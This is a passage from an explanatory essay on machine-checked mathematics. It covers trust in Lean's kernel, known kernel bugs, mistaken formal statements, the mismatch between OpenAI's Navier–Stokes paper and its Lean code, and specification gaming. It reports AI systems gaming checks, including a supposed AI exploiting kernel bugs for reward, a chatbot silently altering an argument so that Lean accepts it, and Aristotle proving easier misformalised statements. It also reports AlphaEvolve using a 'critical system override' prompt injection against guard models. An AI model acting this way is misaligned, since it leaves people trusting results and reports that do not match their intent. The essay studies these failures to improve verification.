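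The news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) says that by 22 November no completed check had found an error, although Sutherland's re-check of the full export with the official kernel was still running. A day earlier, the joint statement had listed that kernel among the checkers used, so the statement may refer to someone else's run. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

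### Reading the statement

A student can learn to read the theorem, even though nobody can read the proof. The *zeta function* takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part. When the real part is greater than 1, the function's value is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ..., and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have real part one half.

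Mathlib already contained this statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that formalised the theory behind it. In Lean it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line gives the name and marks what follows as a proposition, a statement that is either true or false. Each pair of brackets that opens with an underscore contains a condition.

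| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s isn't −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s isn't 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is one half. |

Two details could mislead a reader. Whole numbers in Lean start at 0, so the third row needs n + 1 to start the list at −2. A function in Lean must also have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1, where the function is undefined. The condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the theorem.

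The meaning of 1 / 2 also depends on context. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1 / 2 would equal 0 if 1 and 2 were natural numbers. Here it means one half because `s.re` is a real number.

The statement is correct only if the definition of `riemannZeta` is, and that definition is much longer. But a reader can avoid checking most of it by relying on two theorems in Mathlib: the function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and it is complex differentiable everywhere except at 1. Together, these properties determine the function everywhere except at 1.

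A reader can also test the first formulation against an earlier one. Gomes and Kontorovich had stated the hypothesis in Lean using a related function, eta, and only for real parts strictly between 0 and 1. Eta is zeta multiplied by 1 − 2^(1−s). That factor can be zero only where the real part is 1, so the two functions have the same zeros where the real part is strictly between 0 and 1. A person can follow this comparison without knowing anything about Alpöge's proof.

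### What the verdict rests on

When Lean accepts a theorem, a small part of the program called the *kernel* has checked every step against the rules of Lean's logic. People who accept the Riemann proof therefore rely on the kernel, the axioms, the software that runs the kernel, and the computer.

Alpöge's main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two propositions equal if they imply each other, another lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object, and the third lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection. If he had left a gap or quietly assumed the hypothesis, the list of axioms used would have included an extra one.

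Lean's logic assumes a little more than ordinary mathematics does. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino compare it with standard set theory plus the assumption that infinitely many enormous infinite sets of a certain kind exist. They show that the two systems prove exactly the same statements within a large class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. That class includes equivalent forms of the Riemann hypothesis, so someone who doubts the proof because of Lean's logic would have to doubt the extra assumption or set theory itself.

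The kernel depends on the processor, the operating system and the compiler that turned it into machine instructions. Yu and Jia list past failures at these levels. In 1994 a fault in Intel's Pentium chip produced wrong results in some divisions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in a lecture that a corrupted compiler can subvert a program whose source code is correct.

Repeating the check on different machines is a good defence against accidental faults, because the same fault would have to occur each time for a false proof to pass. The Riemann proof is easy to recheck because con-leche takes only minutes, but few people can spare the 30,000 processor hours needed to recheck the Pythagorean triples proof.

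### Bugs in the kernel

Kernels are small, but they have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a complete Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain definitions. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file three days later to a short proof of "false", from which every other statement follows, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

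Other bugs were harder to exploit. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug affected only proofs that come with malicious code running alongside the kernel, and Lean (2026) issued a corrected version on 22 July. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked. The security company had found a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

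Lean source files can run code while they compile, so a hostile author can use that code, as well as the proof itself, in an attack. The people who checked the Riemann proof therefore exported it to a file with no executable code and ran the checkers on that file. Exporting doesn't stop every attack, since the Collatz exploit still works afterward.

The other defence is to use several checkers written separately. Suppose each of three checkers has one chance in a thousand of accepting a particular false proof. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But if there is also one chance in ten thousand that they share a fault that makes them accept it, the overall chance rises to about one in ten thousand, and adding a fourth checker with the same fault won't lower it.

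Some of the checkers have a common origin. Lean4lean, which accepted all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof, is a translation of the official kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two probably share bugs. The nanoda checker didn't have the bug behind the Collatz file, but Lean's developers say that Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

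This last case is the most worrying for anyone checking a hostile AI's work. Independent faults rarely coincide by accident, but someone who knows about them can combine them on purpose. An AI could also learn to exploit a bug without intending to deceive anyone, if its developers rewarded it for every proof the kernel accepted. When the statement to be proved was false, exploiting a bug would be the only way to earn the reward.

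The strongest answer so far is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Con-leche and a second checker, con-ron, both have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Some program has to check those proofs too, and the checkers still run on ordinary hardware. But one proof about a checker covers every theorem the checker examines, so people have time to study that proof closely. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) recommends this kind of process over rewriting a kernel with more care, since people make mistakes in both the theory and the code. His attempt to verify a checker exposed one such bug.

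None of the known bugs is evidence that the Riemann proof is wrong. The checkers' developers had fixed those bugs months earlier, and a false proof would have had to get past both verified checkers and the others. An error in the statement would be easier to make, and people can look for one by reading a few lines.

### Tymoczko's Martian

Philosophers began to argue about proofs too long for anyone to read after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to 1,936 configurations, by Yu and Jia's count, and used a computer to check them in a calculation nobody could repeat by hand.

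Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that accepting this proof changes what mathematicians mean by "proof". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, which means that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is correct.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. People believe that part because they have evidence that the computer and its program are reliable.
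4. Evidence about machines is empirical, like the evidence of an experiment.
5. Knowledge of the four-colour theorem is therefore partly empirical, unlike knowledge of earlier theorems.

Tymoczko illustrates this with Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon proves many theorems that others can check, and his colleagues come to trust him. Later he announces results too hard for anyone else to follow, which his colleagues accept on the authority of "Simon says". Tymoczko thinks an appeal to a computer has the same form, although there is much better evidence that computers are reliable.

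Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that long calculations by people are empirical in the same way as a computer's. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper relies on her memory, her eyesight and her record of calculating correctly. If Detlefsen and Luker are right, the computer didn't introduce empirical evidence into mathematics. Paul Teller's *Computer Proof* (1980) disputes a different step, arguing that surveyability was never part of what makes something a proof. It only helps people check whether they have a proof, and a computer gives them another way to check.

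Teller's distinction fits machine-checked proofs well. An argument of 17 million lines is either valid or not, regardless of who reads it. But Tymoczko was right that people's reasons for believing it include facts about software and hardware. Fetzer made a similar argument about programs.

The comparison with Simon fits a Lean proof less well. Simon's colleagues have to trust the one who found the result, but mathematicians who accept Alpöge's theorem don't have to trust Claude, because they trust a checker that other people wrote and anyone can inspect. The comparison would fit better if an AI announced a theorem without a certificate.

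### A version for each reader

Yu and Jia don't want mathematicians to have to choose between rejecting long proofs and accepting them blindly. They propose a principle called *Human Understandability*, under which every proof must have a shortened version that each of its readers can handle. A reader a has a budget β(a) of time, memory or attention, and a limit δ(a) on how far the short version may depart in meaning from the original. For every reader a and every proof P, there must be a version P′ that the reader accepts, with

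cost(P′) ≤ β(a) and D(P, P′) ≤ δ(a),

where D measures the difference in meaning. For the Pythagorean triples, one reader might check a small fragment of the 200 terabytes. Another might read a summary of the central contradiction and leave the individual steps to machines. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file, would stand in for each omitted part. If someone changed that part, the code would no longer match.

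A hash shows that the omitted part is unchanged but not that it is correct. If the Riemann proof had a single faulty line, someone who read 100,000 lines chosen at random would have about a 0.6% chance of seeing it. Computer scientists found a way round this in the 1990s by showing that a program can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker who reads only a few random bits will reject a false one at least half the time. Repeating the test soon makes the risk of accepting a false proof negligible. The method reduces the work of checking, which Yu and Jia also want to do, but as with an interactive proof, the checker doesn't learn why the result is true.

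Yu and Jia's principle depends mainly on D, and they admit that nobody has a standard way to measure lost meaning. If readers tolerate a large loss, the theorem with a hash attached would count as an acceptable short version of its proof, so every proof would pass. If they tolerate very little, a proof with no structure may have no acceptable short version. Yu and Jia accept this possibility and say that mathematics might then divide into a part people can understand and a part they can't.

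Nobody yet knows which part the Riemann proof would belong to. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that mathematicians working together could probably turn the proof into a readable text of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which people wrote and understand in parts, runs to about 10,000 journal pages.

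## Whether the checked statement says what was meant

People who rely on a checker have to make sure the statement it checks is the one they meant. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before anyone claimed a proof. Most specifications are longer and newer, and the people who write them have to judge them before seeing any solution.

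### Building the right product

In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), the software engineer Barry Boehm summed up verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" The international standard ISO 9000 makes the same distinction and requires objective evidence for both.

Engineers verify a program by inspecting its code, testing it against each of its requirements, or proving that it meets them. They validate it by building prototypes, walking through realistic scenarios with its future users, and running trials in the conditions where it will work. Boehm wanted them to start before anyone writes the program, by checking that the specification is complete, consistent, feasible and testable. The methods he recommended for this range from interviews and checklists to working models.

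Boehm's data from large projects suggested that correcting a mistake in the requirements after delivery could cost about 100 times as much as correcting it at the start. Tim Menzies and colleagues found no such general pattern in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, so the figure may not apply to modern software. Users of an AI system can have another reason to look for mistakes early. Human programmers often notice gaps in the requirements while they work and ask about them. If an AI system returns only a solution and a certificate, its users have to find more of the gaps themselves.

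### Errors in the Voyager and Galileo software

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sorted 387 software errors into three kinds. Engineers had recorded the errors while testing the assembled systems of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. An internal fault is a mistake inside one piece of code. An interface fault is a wrong interaction with another component, such as data that arrives too late. A functional fault is a departure from what the software needed to do, such as a missing operation or a wrong limit.

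Very few of the errors were internal. Most of those that could endanger the spacecraft were functional faults, and most of the others were interface faults. Lutz also looked for the human mistakes behind them:

| Safety-related errors | Voyager | Galileo |
|---|---|---|
| Share that were interface faults | 36% | 19% |
| Share of interface faults due to misunderstood hardware specifications | 67% | 48% |
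| Share of functional faults due to misunderstood requirements | 62% | 79% |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the importance of requirements, because programmers had tested the separate pieces of code and removed many internal faults before the tests that Lutz studied. Her results therefore describe the errors that remain after good verification, and someone who uses a sound checker is in the same situation.

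### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two people died, although the braking logic had worked as its designers specified.

While flying, an aircraft must not open its ground spoilers, the panels that destroy lift after landing, or reverse its engines' thrust. The designers therefore had to define "on the ground" by things the aircraft could measure. The spoilers could open if each main landing-gear leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the main wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Thrust could be reversed only if both legs carried that load.

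The crew had been told to expect a crosswind, so they came in fast and slightly banked. But the wind had shifted and was partly behind them. The right leg touched down first, and the left followed about nine seconds later, more than halfway along the runway. Until then the load condition was false, and the wheels didn't spin up quickly enough on the flooded surface to meet the wheel-speed condition. So the spoilers and reversers stayed off while the aircraft used up runway.

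The designers had good reason to be cautious. In 1991 a thrust reverser had deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people aboard. Their specification was meant to prevent braking in the air and to allow it whenever the aircraft was on the ground, but it ensured only the first. As with the false alarm at Thule, a proof that the software met its specification would not have helped. The Polish investigators put most of the blame on the crew's decisions in the changing wind, so the specification was one of several causes.

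### How many accidents begin with the requirements

Leveson bases her claim that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements partly on Lutz's figures and partly on her own accident studies. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), she examined five cases from 1996 to 1999. One was the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because its software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for contact with the ground and shut off the engines. The software requirements didn't mention that the sensors could produce this false signal.

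Her own cases also include other kinds of errors. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after a program on Earth reported the force of its thrusters in pound-seconds, although the specification called for newton-seconds. A check against the specification would have caught the error. A Titan rocket failed because someone misplaced the decimal point when typing a constant.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives a lower figure in *Out of Control* (1995), a study of 34 incidents with industrial control systems. It traced 44% mainly to the specification and 15% to design and implementation. Most of the rest came from later changes, operation and maintenance. Both samples are small, and an investigator often has to choose one main cause among many. Together the two studies suggest the specification is the largest single source of such failures, though "virtually all" is too strong.

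### True theorems with the wrong meaning

In mathematics there is no runway or weather to misjudge, but a *formalisation*, the translation of a statement into a language a checker can read, can still go wrong. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a short example. Someone wants to state that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. A correct version in Lean is:

```
∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p
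```

Lean also accepts a proof of this theorem:

```
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

The theorem's name and conclusion are right, but it applies only to a prime number equal to 4. No such number exists, so the theorem is *vacuous*, meaning it holds because there are no cases to which it applies. The checker is correct to accept the proof.

Other wrong statements have some content. A formaliser may add a condition to the original statement and so prove less than the author claimed. If the condition in the example were p > 100, the theorem would be true and useful but would leave out the primes from 3 to 97. A formal definition may also differ from the ordinary one. Lean defines x / 0 as 0, so anyone can prove in Lean that 1 / 0 = 0, which mathematicians would reject.

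*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how such default values can conceal a meaningless definition. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function will therefore compile, and people can prove theorems about a number that the textbook failed to define.

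They use more complicated equations of this kind to argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A faithful translator would have to recognise which definitions make sense, and they show that no program can decide this in general, even with a device that could tell whether any given program will stop. This limit applies to translators that must handle all possible texts. A translator could still require a proof that the number exists before continuing. It would have rejected this bad definition, though it would also reject some good ones.

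### How often formal statements are wrong

Benchmarks for theorem-proving AI give some idea of how common these errors are. One of the best known, miniF2F, has 488 school and olympiad problems, each stated in both ordinary language and formal code. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh had AI systems read each problem in words, translate it into formal code and prove the translation. They counted a success only if the system had proved the problem as stated in words.

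Earlier work had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If the two were independent, about 67% of the problems should have passed both stages, but the best result was about 36%. Ospanov and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the benchmark, where the formal and informal versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. Some disagreements were simplifications that made a problem easier, and others were errors. After they corrected the benchmark, the best result rose to 70%.

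Human experts also make these mistakes. *ReForm* (2025), a paper on automatic translation, reports a review of 859 formal statements that found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of those written by experts. The figures depend on what reviewers count as an error, so they don't give a general rate, but they show that a published formal statement can remain wrong for years while many people use it.

Errors are harder to control when machines produce the statements in bulk. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users soon disputed the announcement. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and said he couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Another user said that in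 algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only on results that were already in Lean's main library. These are users' comments on particular books, and nobody has measured the whole collection. Other AI systems did most of the project's checks for faithfulness.

### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

People can also misjudge what a formal proof confirms even when its statement is correct. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. The company released a 166-page written proof along with a Lean formalisation. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the written proof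 but found it very hard to read.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found two differences. One is in a step where the proof recovers a function from its rate of change in a fixed direction. The paper claims a bound on the first m derivatives of the recovered function, given bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the rate of change. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on m + 5.

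The extra derivative comes from summing an infinite series differently. The series has one term for each point of a flat grid, and the number of points at distance r from the centre grows roughly in proportion to r. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/r³, so the total at distance r shrinks like 1/r², which is just fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/r⁴, which requires one more derivative. The functions in the construction have derivatives of every order, so the weaker bound can serve the same purpose if later steps allow for it, as they evidently do in the Lean proof.

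The other, larger difference is in an argument that two solutions must coincide. The paper and the code give different bounds on a term involving pressure, using different methods. Only the bound in the code depends on how sharply the velocity varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues note that one bound can't be derived from the other by a simple substitution.

They blame the way AI systems usually produce such proofs. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and that test doesn't reward following the original argument. In a small example, they gave a chatbot a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. They told the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation,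 (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch, and that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find it. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, but he and his colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is right.

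The study therefore gives no reason to doubt the theorem. It matters more to people who want to understand the theorem, because they will read the paper's argument, which the checker did not verify. They could learn a faulty reason for a true result, or reuse a bound from the paper believing that a machine had confirmed it.

The formal statement of the theorem needs its own review. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a separate formalisation of the problem, shows some of the choices involved. The official equations apply from time zero onwards, so a formaliser has to define the rate of change at time zero using only later times. The official text also has errata, which the formaliser has to decide how to handle. Even an exact formalisation would keep any flaw in the official problem, and Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*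 reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

### Testing a specification by machine

Supporters of checking can reply that machines can also do much of the validation. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that requiring AI to write in a formally verified language "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but wrong proofs. A commenter on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that making proofs easy to produce also helps with the rest, because people can try out a statement, see what follows from it and revise it.

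Engineers have done this with chip designs since the 1990s. Suppose they want to confirm that a chip acknowledges every request. If a mistake in the model prevents requests from ever occurring, the property passes vacuously. Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM described an automatic test for this in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). The test replaces part of the property with something impossible, so that it becomes, for example, "after every request, 0 equals 1". If the new property also passes, the acknowledgement was irrelevant to the result.

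In their experience, about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and each case pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings. Vacuous statements can also be detected in Lean by deriving a contradiction from their conditions. For example, a prover will immediately derive one from "p is prime" and "p = 4".

Other tests can find errors in a specification that isn't vacuous. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification.

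*Mutation* means making a deliberate change to see whether it affects the result of the check. If engineers alter a correct sorting program so that it drops the last number, and the altered program still passes, they learn that the specification is missing a requirement. They can also alter the specification. If they change "at least as large as" to "larger than", a correct program fails on the list 3, 1, 3, and they learn that they have to decide how to handle repeated numbers.

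Test cases are examples that the specification should accept or reject. Given the input 3, 1, 2, a specification for sorting should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject an empty list. People who write specifications tend to think of correct outputs, but here only the empty list reveals the mistake.

Trying to disprove a statement can also expose an error. Someone might write in Lean the seemingly obvious statement that every natural number n is larger than n − 1. It fails at n = 0, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives and so 0 − 1 equals 0. If a prover refutes a statement that everyone believes, either the belief or the formalisation is wrong, and people can look at the counterexample to find out which.

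In double formalisation, two people separately translate the same request into a formal statement, and a machine tries to prove that the two statements are equivalent. Suppose one person wrote only that the output must be in ascending order, while the other wrote that it must also contain the same numbers as the input. The machine would then report that, for a non-empty input, an empty list satisfies the first statement but not the second.

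Like separately written proof checkers, the two versions can share a mistake. In an experiment reported in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Two AI translators with similar training might also share a misreading.

| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
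|---|---|---|
| Vacuity detection | Conditions that never apply | Conditions that apply but are wrong |
| Mutation | Missing requirements and requirements with no effect | Requirements that have an effect nobody wanted |
| Test cases | Conflicts with examples someone thought of | Situations nobody thought of |
| Proof of the opposite | Statements that are false as written | True statements that are too weak or irrelevant |
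| Double formalisation | Points on which two writers differ | Mistakes that both writers made |

Suppose, for illustration, that a specification has 40 conditions, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then about 33%. If these tests together catch four out of five errors, it falls to about 8%. That is a large improvement for little human effort, but the remaining errors will mostly be the kind that machines are bad at finding.

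### Questions only the purpose can settle

Many of these tests end with a question about a particular case, which a person has to answer. For example, a test may show that the list 3, 1, 3 could become either 1, 3 or 1, 3, 3 when sorted. A club sorting membership numbers to send out letters wants each number once, while a teacher sorting exam marks to find the middle one needs every mark. A specification that removes repeats and one that keeps them are both consistent and would pass every test in the table, so only someone who knows what the list is for can tell which is right.

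That person doesn't need to know how the sorting program works or read the whole specification, because judging a single case is much easier than noticing an omission in a page of formulas. This supports the view that people don't need to examine the solution if they understand the question. But they can judge only the cases they see, and a machine can produce a revealing case only if it has something to compare the specification with.

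At Warsaw, if another engineer had defined "on the ground" as any main wheel touching the runway, a program comparing this with the original definition would have found that the two disagree about a landing on one wheel. The engineers would then have had to decide how much load on the wheels should enable the brakes. A lower threshold would let an aircraft stop sooner after an uneven landing, but a faulty sensor could also more easily enable the brakes in the air. A proof can show what each threshold would allow, but the choice between them depends on how likely and how harmful each kind of failure is.

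## Solutions that expose a flaw in the problem

Even a well-tested specification may contain a mistake, and a powerful solver may return an answer that exploits it. Critics of relying on checks say the people who notice the mistake will be those who understand the answer. Researchers have described many such answers, and some recorded how they found the mistake.

### How a search finds the gap

If the people who write a specification leave something out, it also accepts solutions they did not intend, and these form a gap. For example, a specification for a footbridge might state the load but not the wind. Suppose that of the designs that carry the load, all but one in 100,000 would also survive a gale.

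An optimiser looks for the cheapest accepted design. Since A includes everything in I, the cheapest design in A can't cost more than the cheapest in I. If bracing a bridge against wind costs money, the cheapest design in A will probably leave it out. This can happen even if A contains only one unbraced design that isn't in I.

The size of the gap still has some effect, because real optimisers don't examine every design. Suppose every design in the gap is cheaper than every intended one, and the optimiser takes the cheapest of N accepted designs drawn at random. The chance that it takes a dangerous one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N.

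| Designs examined | Chance of choosing a dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

If engineers closed 99% of the gap, the chance in the last row would fall to about 10%. A search of 100 million designs would raise it back to 99.995%.

The argument assumes that meeting the forgotten requirement makes a solution worse on the measure being optimized, such as price. If a bridge's price had nothing to do with how well it stood up to wind, the cheapest design would be no more likely to be dangerous than a random one. Programs that search for proofs also tend to find gaps, because they usually stop at the first proof they find. If a slip in the wording makes a statement easier to prove, they are more likely to solve the faulty version than the intended one.

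### Jumping creatures and landing aircraft

Early examples came from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidates, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose algorithms produced something unexpected.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a long pole with a heavy "head" that kicked its foot off the ground and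 fell over head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on a braking cable, and a simulator penalised large forces on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to be hard, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Forces too large for the simulator to store were recorded as zero, so software that would have destroyed the aircraft got a perfect score.

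Krcah and Feldt each became suspicious because of a score, before they understood the solution. But they couldn't tell from the score what was wrong. Krcah had to watch the creature, and Feldt had to trace the force calculation.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scoring programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary system in which a language model rewrites computer programs and a scoring program supplied by the user ranks the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of it on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve also found loopholes in the scoring.

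The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. To find a counterexample, AlphaEvolve had to construct a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, a member of the team, describes the first attempt in *math discovery at scale* (2025). The scoring program accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the distances differed by too little for the program to detect.

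The team fixed the score by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If the shortest side shrinks to a hundredth of its length, the error must now shrink 10,000-fold to keep the same score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner was the same distance from three other corners, which mathematicians already knew to be possible. It found none in which every corner was the same distance from four others.

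One logic puzzle had a loophole that could not be detected from the score. Three guards, played by inexpensive language models, stand in front of doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the complicated questions.

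After many rewordings, a program earned $110 every time. Its question included a "critical system override" with an order for the guard to answer truthfully. A note that AlphaEvolve generated during the search described the plan as *prompt injection*, which means using text to override a language model's instructions. A perfect honest strategy would also have earned $110, so the score didn't reveal the trick, but anyone who read the question could see it. Replacing the language models with simple programs that followed the guards' rules would also have exposed it, because a program written to lie would have ignored the override.

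In a similar game, AlphaEvolve had to identify hidden functions by questioning a language model that had access to them. The model was instructed not to reveal a function, but some questions led it to include the formula in its answer. The team then limited the model's answers to "yes" and "no".

Another task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. The Olympiad used n = 2,025, for which the answer is 2,112. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that worked for every n but scored it only when n was a perfect square, such as 36 or 2,025. The best program was optimal for those sizes but only sometimes optimal for the other sizes they tried.

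### Erdős problems with an easier wording

Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Problem 124 in Lean. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom explained within hours of the first post that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

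The problem is about sums of powers. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, and list all their powers in order. Each base contributes its own 1, because any number to the power 0 is 1:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, ...

The easier version asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different entries in this list. A known result, Brown's criterion, gives the answer "yes" if each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones. For any entry x, the powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The total for the three bases is therefore at least

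(x − 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = x − 1,

which is just enough. The same argument works for any bases whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, as the problem requires.

The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, leaves out the 1s, so the list begins with 3 and Brown's criterion fails immediately. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Tao says Erdős omitted a key hypothesis when he restated the problem. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the question but called this speculation. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had already remarked that the proof was very short and asked for someone to check the statement before people got excited.

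The mathematician John Baez mentions another case, Problem 480, for which Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalisation.

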